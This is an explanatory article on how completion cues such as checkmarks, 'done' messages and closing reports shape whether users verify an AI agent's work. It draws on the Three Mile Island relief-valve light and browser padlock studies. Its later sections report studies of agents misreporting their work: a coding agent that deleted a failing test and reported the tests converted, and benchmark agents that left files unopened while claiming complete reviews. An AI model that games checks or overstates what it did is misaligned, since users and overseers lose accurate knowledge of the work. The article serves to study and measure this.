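# How completion cues in AI agents affect whether users check the work

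## What a completion cue is and when its result is worth checking

A completion cue is anything in a program's interface that suggests a task is finished or correct, such as a checkmark, the word "done" or a passing test. Such cues are much older than AI, but they matter more in AI agents because an agent carries out a long task for a user who is often doing something else. A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. A computer-use agent operates websites or programs through their screens, using the pointer and keyboard as a person would. When either agent stops, the user sees a cue and has to either accept the result or verify it, which means trying to find out whether it is right.

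### How an agent gets to "done"

Both kinds of agent run in a loop around a language model, a system that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies either with a request to use a tool, say to list the files in a folder, or with a message for the user. After a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it back to the model. A task can take hundreds of rounds. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes something like "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which Bolin says signals a "termination state". The model may well have run tests along the way, but no step in the loop compares the finished files with the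 user's request.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the feature that lets Claude models operate a desktop, describes the same loop with different tools. Claude requests a screenshot, then a click, then some typing, then another screenshot. In the sample code, the comment "task complete" marks the point where Claude replies without requesting a tool. The loop also stops after a fixed number of rounds, ten by default, and the code returns the conversation in either case. After a click, the application only has to send back a short text such as "OK", and Claude needs a new screenshot to see what the click did. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

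### The kinds of cue

Users see the end of this loop, and the steps on the way to it, in several forms.

| Cue | Example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Icon | A green checkmark beside a step | A status field, which the model itself may fill in |
| Status word | "Completed" | The same field, or the end of the loop |
| Closing report | A paragraph on what the agent did | Text that the model writes at the end |
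| Test result | "12 tests passed" | A program that ran the code and compared its output with an expected one |
| Trace | A list of commands, clicks and pages | The record of the agent's steps, in full or condensed |
| Evidence artifact | An attached screenshot, recording, log or page | The state of a screen or system at some moment |
| Confidence display | "90% sure", or highlighting on doubtful passages | An estimate of how likely the output is to be right |
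| Prompt | "Place this order?" | A rule about when the agent must stop and ask |

The prompt belongs in the table because a request for approval also suggests that everything up to that point is in order.

Cues that look equally official can have very different origins. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the model keeps a to-do list and marks each item "completed" itself. Sample code in an earlier version of Anthropic's page prints a green checkmark whenever the status field contains that word. The checkmark is therefore the model's own statement in another typeface. (Newer Claude models work without the list unless a developer turns it on.)

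A test result can be better evidence because a separate program produces it. But *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for designing coding agents around their users, points out that developers rarely write tests before giving an AI tool a task, so the tool writes the tests together with the code. These tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what the user meant, as well as checking the code.

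### Three things "done" can mean

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to order a black ink cartridge for the office printer, to arrive by Friday. The agent clicks "Place order" and writes "Done". At the least, this means that the agent clicked the button. It may also mean that the shop now has an order, but the click doesn't guarantee that, because the shop may have declined the card or a pop-up asking for a phone number may have blocked the order. And it may mean that the order is what the user wanted, but the cartridge could be for a different printer or arrive on Monday.

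Each meaning needs its own evidence. The "OK" that an application returns after a click shows only that the agent issued the action. A screenshot of the shop's confirmation page shows that the order exists. Neither shows which printer is in the office, so the user has to supply that knowledge when checking. In a programming example from Bolin's article, the agent reports that it added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture, and the user answers that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The report is true, but the user still does not have what they wanted. Wang and colleagues use "task alignment" to mean the match between the task the user intends and the task the agent infers. An agent can perfectly execute a task it inferred wrongly. Overclaiming is a cruder failure, in which a closing report describes work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.

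### Overreliance, automation bias and appropriate checking

The terms for users who accept too much come from research on automation, much of it on aviation. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. It defines misuse as over-reliance, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Current work on AI defines overreliance more narrowly, which makes cases easier to count. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, defines it as accepting incorrect AI output, and underreliance as rejecting correct output.

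Automation bias is one route to overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation raised no alarm, and to commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. A completion cue encourages both kinds of error. A user might look no further because the agent gave no warning, which is an omission error, or forward a flawed report because the agent called it finished, which is a commission error.

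An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so these figures are no guide to ordinary practice, but they do show that expertise gives only partial protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of older experiments, similarly concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.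 It also finds that complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do when people start an agent so they can get on with something else.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* credits Lee and colleagues with the idea of appropriate reliance, which depends on understanding what a system can and cannot do, not simply on trusting it more. Appropriate checking applies this idea to verification. It means checking as much as the likelihood and seriousness of an error warrant, and no more. Whether checking is appropriate depends on the user's decision, whereas overreliance, as defined above, depends on the outcome. Someone who sensibly skips a check on a trivial task may therefore accept a wrong output without having made a bad decision.

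### When a check pays

An expected-value rule makes the standard precise. Let p be the chance that the result contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error if it is there, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose one result in ten is wrong (p = 0.1), finding the error now saves an hour later (L = 60 minutes), and a check takes two minutes (c = 2). If the check finds half of all errors (d = 0.5), it saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average and is worth doing. If it finds only one error in five (d = 0.2), it saves 1.2 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The break-even point is d = 1/3. The effect of the detection rate is easy to overlook because people tend to argue about whether to check in terms of the agent's reliability and the stakes, which are the same in both cases.

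Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also calculates how long a user should check. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the notation above, d then rises with c, quickly at first and more slowly later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as (p × L / κ) × e^(−V/κ) is greater than 1, so the best checking time is κ × ln(pL/κ), or zero if p is below κ/L. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, and an error loses the user 600 minutes if it escapes but takes 10 minutes to repair if caught, which makes L 590. Checking is then worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time.

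In the model, the best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and about 4 minutes at 2%, yet errors survive in the same 0.85% of results in both cases. A more reliable agent therefore makes the work faster but doesn't lower the share of results with surviving errors, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making checking easier does lower that share. The exact equality depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo shows that it doesn't hold exactly under others, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

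### Where a cue enters the calculation

A cue can change behaviour by changing what the user believes about p, or by changing the real values of d and c. A checkmark changes the user's belief, making an error seem less likely without making it any easier to find. A link from the closing report to the shop's order page makes the check itself easier, since the user can now compare the cartridge number in ten seconds.

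*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to earlier experiments in which explanations of an AI's answer failed to reduce overreliance. If working through the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, there is no reason to expect people to check more. The framework predicts less overreliance when the task is harder and the explanation shortens the work.

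How much a cue should lower a user's estimate of p depends on how often it also appears on bad work. If p is 0.1, correct results always pass a certain test, and half of the wrong results also pass, then a pass lowers the chance of an error to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and the two-minute check with d = 0.5 is no longer worth doing. If 90% of wrong results pass, the chance is still 9.1%, and the check is still worth doing. A "done" message that appears at the end of every run, good or bad, should not change the estimate at all. Errors that survive a test are also likely to be the inconspicuous ones, so d may fall together with p. The extreme case is the silent defect, an error that no visible signal reveals, which researchers have used to study programmers' trust in passing checks.

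Underestimating an agent's error rate does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. In Lijo's example, if the true error rate is above 8.5%, a user who thinks it is a tenth of that rate appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the extra errors are counted. A user who overestimates the rate tenfold loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures to check. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. This fits the prediction, but the result comes from one model following explicit costs and is not evidence about people. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of confirmation steps in agent tasks, raises the same concern about human users,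 who may stop verifying when vendors' messages rest on optimistic benchmark scores.

Users could in principle correct a wrong belief through experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. It assumes that only those who verify learn the truth about the AI's quality, while the others get a noisier and more favorable signal. If so, a cue that discourages checking also keeps users from getting the information that would show whether the cue deserved trust. By Lijo's calculation, a user would need 352 consecutive checked results without an error, on the same kind of task, to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

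### Checking, finding errors and feeling sure

Studies of cues measure three outcomes. The checking rate is the share of results that users try to verify. The error-detection rate is the share of the errors present that they find. Confidence is how sure they feel that the result is right. The rule above shows why one of these can't stand in for the others. The share of errors caught is the checking rate multiplied by d, so a detection rate of 30% may mean that every user made a weak check, or that three users in ten made a perfect one. A reminder to check could help only in the second case, because in the first everyone already checks.

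Suppose 100 results contain ten errors. With one interface, users check all 100 results and find two of the errors. With another, they check 50 and find three. If each check takes two minutes and each error found saves an hour, users of the first interface spend 200 minutes checking to save 120, while users of the second spend 100 to save 180. The first interface therefore has the higher checking rate but the worse outcome. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because someone who accepts all 100 results without looking at them would score 90%. Wang and colleagues' proposed measure of verifiability has this problem, since it is the agreement between a user's judgment and the truth.

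Surveys suggest that users' confidence is a particularly poor sign of whether they checked the work. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI for a programming task. About 53% described running the code, and about 3% mentioned automated tests. Running a program will reveal a crash, but a wrong number can easily go unnoticed. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they reported, but it was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Most of them used chatbots rather than agents, and they described their checks from memory.

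Trust does not predict checking well either. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = .01). The survey used only one question for each, and given its margin of error, trust and checking may still be weakly related. Even so, the result shows that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of checks.

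A check can also raise a user's confidence more than it should. If p is 0.1 and a check with d = 0.2 finds nothing, the chance of an error falls only from 10% to 8.2%, which doesn't justify feeling certain. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, accordingly has separate columns for skepticism, verification and reliance. It marks a trivia experiment under both verification and reliance, and a maze-solving experiment under reliance only.

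The error-detection rate is the hardest of these to obtain because someone has to know which results are wrong. Experimenters usually solve this by planting an error, called a seeded defect, and counting how many people find it. A survey doesn't provide this count. O'Brien and colleagues could record that a researcher ran the code and felt satisfied, but not whether the code was right.

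## Two older status indicators that people misread

People misread status indicators long before AI agents produced any. In the control room of a nuclear plant in 1979, operators saw a light that showed a command had been sent and took it as proof that the command had worked. Web users have taken the browser padlock, which describes the connection, as a sign that the website is honest. The control-room case is a single accident, documented in great detail. Researchers have tested the padlock and similar browser icons in experiments, including one with millions of users.

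### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out.

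The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. When the light indicated that this power was off, the operators assumed the valve had shut. Nothing in the control room showed the valve's position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

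Other readings were inconsistent with a closed valve. The shift supervisor later recalled temperatures of around 230°F in the drain pipe behind the valve, and recorded data show a peak of 285°F. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve, the block valve, at 130°F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew was used to readings near 200°F, and the supervisor attributed the additional heat to the valve's brief opening. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping water was collecting, but the operators did not connect it with the valve.

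The light was only part of the problem. According to the NRC, no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, so the staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. That level was high even as the reactor lost water, and the operators, afraid of overfilling the system, cut back the emergency cooling. More than 100 alarms also went off within minutes. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone had the block valve closed, and part of the core melted. The small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health. Closing the block valve in the first minutes would have been an easy way to test the light and would also have stopped the leak, but an operator who believes the light has little reason to try it.

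Another fault that morning involved two valves whose lights showed their true position. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. No water was getting through, because the valves, which were further along, were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other. The valves stayed closed until eight minutes in, when a colleague saw from the lights that they were closed and opened them.

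After the accident, the NRC required every holder of an operating license, and every applicant for one, to provide the kind of indicator that had been missing, one that shows the control room the position of relief and safety valves. The requirement is Item II.D.3 in the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

This case applies most directly to a checkmark that an agent sets because it has carried out an action. If "Order placed" appears because the click went through, the cue has the same flaw as the light. The equivalent of a position sensor is a step that opens the shop's order page and reads it, though the user still has to judge whether it is the right order. Users of agents are worse off than the operators in one respect, because the operators had a hot pipe and a flooded sump as contrary evidence, whereas someone who reads "Done" on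 a phone usually sees none without looking for it.

### What the padlock shows

The padlock, unlike the light, was accurate. Browsers show it when a site uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody between the browser and the site can read or alter the traffic. The padlock doesn't show whether the site's operator is honest. A fake bank page can use HTTPS, and so display the padlock, while stealing the user's password.

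Few people read the padlock that narrowly. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey in which Google researchers asked 1,880 people what the icon meant and let them choose several answers. Only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else. Google, which dates the research to 2021, describes these people as the ones who understood the icon precisely. The most common mistake, made by 59%, was to expect further protections as well as a secure connection. Another 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

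Reading the lock icon as a sign that a site is trustworthy is dangerous because nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS and so display the lock too, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The post gives no exact figure. The FBI had already advised the public in 2019, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon" (quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

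The padlock has kept the same meaning, but it has become less useful as evidence of whether a site is honest. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, and by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. If 95% of honest sites and 95% of phishing sites show a padlock, seeing one doesn't help a user tell which kind of site they are on. A missing padlock is more informative about the connection, because it is now uncommon.

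Google acted on this in September 2023 by replacing the lock in Chrome 117 with a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders like those often used for settings menus. According to the Chromium Blog, Google chose the icon because it does not suggest trustworthiness and is more obviously clickable. Chrome kept the lock inside the panel that the icon opens, next to the text about the connection, and continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

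### A padlock, a tune icon or no icon

Before the change, the same survey had tested how the icons affect people's decisions. The respondents, all recent Chrome users from the United States, saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Its address bar showed a padlock, a tune icon or no icon, chosen at random for each person. The researchers asked whether the shop seemed trustworthy and secure, whether the person would probably continue with an order, and then where they would click to learn more.

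| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue with the order | 74% | 53% | 50% |
| Mentioned the padlock or its absence when explaining their rating | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among everyone else | 63% | about 63% | 61% |
| Clicked the icon, or the place where it used to be | 50% | 40% | 16% |

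(The 63% for the tune icon follows from the other figures in its column.)

Removing the padlock lowered the share of people who would continue by more than 20 percentage points, and nearly all of the drop came from people who mentioned the icon. Whether people mentioned it was not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker than the one between icons, but it suggests that an icon can have a large average effect even when most people ignore it. Fewer people noticed a missing padlock than noticed one that was there, so if a designer leaves out a checkmark to signal doubt, many users will probably miss it.

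The respondents next saw the panel behind the icon, which stated that the connection was secure. Among those who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share who would continue rose to 78% in both groups. That reaction makes sense for someone worried about encryption but not for someone worried about fraud, because a fraudulent shop could have shown the same details about its connection, certificate and cookies. A details panel behind an agent's checkmark could reassure people in the same way, by restating in a sentence what the icon had already shown.

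The survey measured people's intentions in a shop where they could not lose money. It included no fraudulent sites, so it cannot show whether any icon helps people detect them. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues point out that people probably think about the lock more when asked about trustworthiness than they would while shopping.

### Icons in real use

Chrome's other trust indicator, the name of a site's legal owner, was tested in everyday browsing. Browsers used to show this name beside the address of any site with an Extended Validation certificate, for which an outside body checks which legal entity owns the site. The name was meant to help customers tell the real company from an imitation. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) analysed two weeks in January 2019 during which Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users and showed it to a control group of the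 same size, with millions of installations in each group. Hiding the name simulated a visit to a perfect copy of a company's site that lacked only the name.

User behavior barely changed. People submitted forms on 43.49% of page visits without the name and 43.45% with it, and they accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card about equally often. They also stayed as long and downloaded as much. Only one of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates had a clear drop in visits after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The method could not detect subtler reactions, such as typing a throwaway password.

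Users who saw the company name did open the information panel more often, on 0.25% of page loads (one in 400), compared with one in 5,000 for users who did not see it. But they were not clearly more likely to open the certificate itself, which is the nearest thing in the data to verifying the owner. They did so about 22 times per million page loads with the name and 17 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the name attracted accidental clicks because it was large, or that people were curious about it but didn't use it to make decisions. This is a reason for studies of agents not to count every click on a "details" link as a check.

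The same researchers surveyed more than 1,200 people, who saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country code beside the company's name. At most 8% in any group remarked on the code, and it made no measurable difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Soon afterward, O'Brien (2019), in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, announced that Chrome 77 would move the company's name into the panel that opens when users click the lock icon.

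An icon mattered much more in the shop survey than a company's name did in real browsing, likely in part because survey participants were told to judge the site. The indicators also differ, since the padlock was familiar and few people noticed the name. A field trial of the padlock itself would be better evidence, but the Chromium Blog reports only that users who got the neutral "tune" icon opened the site controls more often and did not express confusion. In the survey, fewer people had clicked the tune icon than the padlock. The two results need not conflict, because the survey asked where people would look for security information, while the trial counted openings for any purpose, including changing a setting.

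Only one of these experiments used a site that people should have rejected. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, sent a fake security warning to 266 IT staff at a university, with a link to a copy of the university's login page. Half the links used HTTPS. Among people who opened the email, 72% followed the HTTPS link and 60% followed the HTTP link. The rates at which people then entered a password were 58% and 55.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. After exclusions, only about 140 people had detectably opened the email, and a standard calculation gives about 240 per group for a good chance of detecting a 12-point gap. HTTPS also changed the text of the link, not just the browser's icons. The test therefore leaves open whether the padlock makes people easier to deceive, but it shows that many IT staff will type a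 password into a fake page with or without one.

Users can read too much into an agent's checkmark that means only "all steps ran", as they do with the padlock. The checkmark may be worse, because "completed" can mean different things in different products or models, while HTTPS has a public definition that every browser applies. The company-name trial suggests that removing the checkmark won't by itself make users check the work. Thompson and colleagues prefer active warnings about problems to signs that all is well, and an agent could likewise flag any step it failed to confirm. This works only if the warnings catch most failures, since users will also take the absence of a warning as a sign that the work is fine.

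### A label that says a person has checked

A checkmark can also mean that somebody has already checked the work, and relying on it may then be reasonable. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. Half of the course came with podcasts, question lists and study guides that an AI tool had generated from the lecturer's documents. A teaching assistant the students knew compared everything with the sources and corrected it before release. The materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the teaching assistant's name.

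Notes from conversations with 36 students show how the label affected them. One had been listening for mistakes and relaxed after seeing it. Another was glad to "focus on understanding rather than fact-checking". A third said the label "made me more critical, not less". Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage with the material without ending their scrutiny, but they also describe it as a shortcut that replaces systematic checking. The third student's explanation suggests how both can be true, because this student was still thinking hard but had begun asking questions about depth instead of whether the material was right.

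Since a competent person had already looked for those errors, the students could reasonably stop looking for them. Their exam results are consistent with this view but do not prove it. The share of marks below an important grade boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points in the half of the course with the new materials, compared with the other half and the previous year. But the students received extra study materials and a label together, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. The researchers also did not plant any errors or count how many the students noticed.

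Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in place after the checking behind it has become cursory, either because there is too much material to check in the time available or because an updated model makes new kinds of mistakes. The assistant needed about half an hour for each week's materials, mostly for checking, while generating more material takes almost no effort. Students who had learned to rely on the label would then stop looking for errors just as more got through. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what and when, and logging how long it took and what changed, so that staff can notice a decline in checking before it harms students.

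The students trusted this label because they had met the person behind it, and the researchers doubt that an unknown or anonymous checker would carry the same weight. An agent's checkmark usually has no such person behind it. When a coding model ticks off its own to-do list, no second party has checked the work. The warning does apply to products in which a person or a separate program reviews the agent's work before the checkmark appears. A green icon looks the same whether that review took ten minutes or two seconds, but a dated record of the review, one click away, would let users see the difference.

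### Changing only the icon

None of these studies isolates the effect of the checkmark on an agent's result, and a limited search found no experiment that varies only the icon and counts how many people check the work. The closest study, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), tested AI models instead of people. It varied the trust signals that coding assistants saw when installing research software and recorded whether they took any step to verify the software. They did so in 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of 384 without one. Checking was so rare that the result is little evidence of whether such signals discourage it. In these trials, a finished installation almost never meant that the assistant had checked what it installed.

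The missing experiment would be easy to set up. Dang and Nguyen propose a version for teaching materials, in which students receive identical content with or without the label. They also propose comparing a named checker with an anonymous one. In a version for agents, participants would receive the same finished tasks, some with deliberately added defects, under a green checkmark, a neutral icon or no icon. The tasks would have to be ones that a fair number of people check anyway. Otherwise, as in the study of coding assistants, too few people would check for the experiment to detect a difference. The researchers would also have to record what people opened and which defects they found, because the shop survey and the company-name trial give such different impressions of how much an icon matters.

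## The agent's closing report and how often it overstates the work

An agent's checkmark often appears in its closing report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organization Transluce, describes an example. As part of removing a program's auto-commit feature, a coding agent had to convert the integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". In its report, it wrote "Integration Tests Converted ✅" and counted 16 converted tests in the file, but did not mention the deleted one. Running the tests would not have alerted the user, because the failing test was no longer among them.

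A better report would separate what the agent did, what it observed and what it left out:

> I converted 16 tests in `resume_test.go` from auto-commit to manual-commit. The code compiles and passes linting. [Result of running the 16 tests, or "I have not run them."] `TestResumeFromCurrentBranch_WithEntireCheckpointTrailer` was failing and I could not convert it, so I deleted it. Could you decide whether the program still needs the behavior it checked?

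Linting is an automatic search for common mistakes in code. The square brackets mark a result that the agent's reasoning does not mention and that the agent would have to take from its log. Deleting the test may have been the right choice if the test covered only the old feature, but the user can't judge that without knowing that the agent deleted it.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recommend that a claim of completion name the version of the work it refers to, the conditions of any check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should "start normally". The user's next attempt to start it hung. Their corrected version of the report gives the result of the agent's test and adds, "Startup in OpenCode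 remains to be checked."

Yang and colleagues say they did not test how this wording affects readers' decisions. It could direct users to the gap, but it could also make them trust the rest of the report too much. To score agents, they propose comparing overstated, accurate and over-cautious reports of the same work. A trial with users could use the same three versions. The over-cautious version is needed because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing, which would leave users checking work that is fine.

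### Comparing a report with the agent's record

Overclaiming is easiest to prove when the agent's own record shows whether a claim is true, such as a claim to have read a file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test based on this idea. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review between 100 and 519 files, write a short brief and state how it scoped its review. One task is a security audit of a billing service, and another is a review of 240 mathematical proofs.

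The researchers save every command the agent runs and its output. They use a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. If the agent left any file unopened, another AI model compares the report with the list of files and decides whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed a complete review. Each task also contains one to four deliberately planted defects, so the researchers can see what an incomplete review misses.

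They tested twelve models, with 20 runs per task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did and wrote | Runs | Share of all runs | Seeded defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

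Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user, either by not disclosing this or by making a false claim. About 55% of all runs (0.679 × 0.804) were therefore both incomplete and misleading. The file collections fit within the amount of text each proprietary model can handle at once, so a lack of space does not explain why those models left files unread.

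If a report didn't admit a gap, that told the reader very little about whether the agent had opened every file. At most 37% of the 988 reports outside the "admitted it" row came from an agent that had opened every file, compared with 32% of all 1,140 reports.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed seeded defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file (58.2% against 32.4%). This is probably because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. The ratio is rough because the two groups contain different mixes of tasks. Users of agents that admitted a gap knew the review was incomplete, but these agents missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot.

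Some misleading reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening one. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so a user would know where to start checking.

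These rates apply to long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The model that judged the reports gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of incomplete runs, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

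The choice of denominator changes the direction of the result in a further experiment with six of the models. Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that work on its behalf) or forbade it. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Users were better off with subagents, because the share of all reviews that were both incomplete and misleading fell from 46% to about 31%, and agents reported 69.6% of the seeded defects instead of 49.9%.

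### Why one study finds 55% and another 1.8%

Transluce found a much lower rate. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the 4,788 sessions it analysed from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to log and share. Transluce defined overselling as messages that would give a reasonable user too favorable a picture of the work, or of how well the agent had verified it, when the agent had the evidence to give an accurate one.

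Much of the gap comes from the severity threshold. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant, as when an agent invented a test result, or had serious consequences, as when unreviewed code went live. Overselling of any severity occurred in 34.7% of sessions. In one of the less severe cases, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. The user could check the link at a glance. OverclaimBench has no severity threshold, so a single unopened file that the agent fails to mention is enough to count.

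The tasks also differ. A review of hundreds of files is tedious and gives the agent a chance to cut corners in every run, whereas many everyday requests are small enough to finish. Overclaiming is much less common in studies of shorter tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents a small project, a one-line instruction and a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Each of the 14 set-ups had 12 runs, and most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents over 504 steps and confirmed 13 overclaims.

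The 80.4% from OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete runs, so only the 55% is comparable with a share of all sessions. A session is also larger than a run. It can contain many reports, and it counts if it includes even one oversold claim.

| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Benchmark runs that were incomplete and misleading | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports in SWE-chat with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
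| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions with any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Transluce's own sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |

The figures of 37.2% and 34.7% are close, but they come from the same collection, so they are weak evidence about other users. In Transluce's own sessions, the same judging procedure found overselling in 5.7%, about a sixth of the public rate. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, and the study does not separate their effects. To know how far to trust its agent's reports, a team would have to compare a sample of them with the logs.

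### What goes wrong in ordinary reports

Yang and colleagues studied what agents get wrong by collecting cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some of the page's controls were unchanged |
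| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.)

The agents had usually done real work. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Checking the tests would not have revealed the mistake, because they passed. It was visible only in the original request, which the user saw still showed conflicts.

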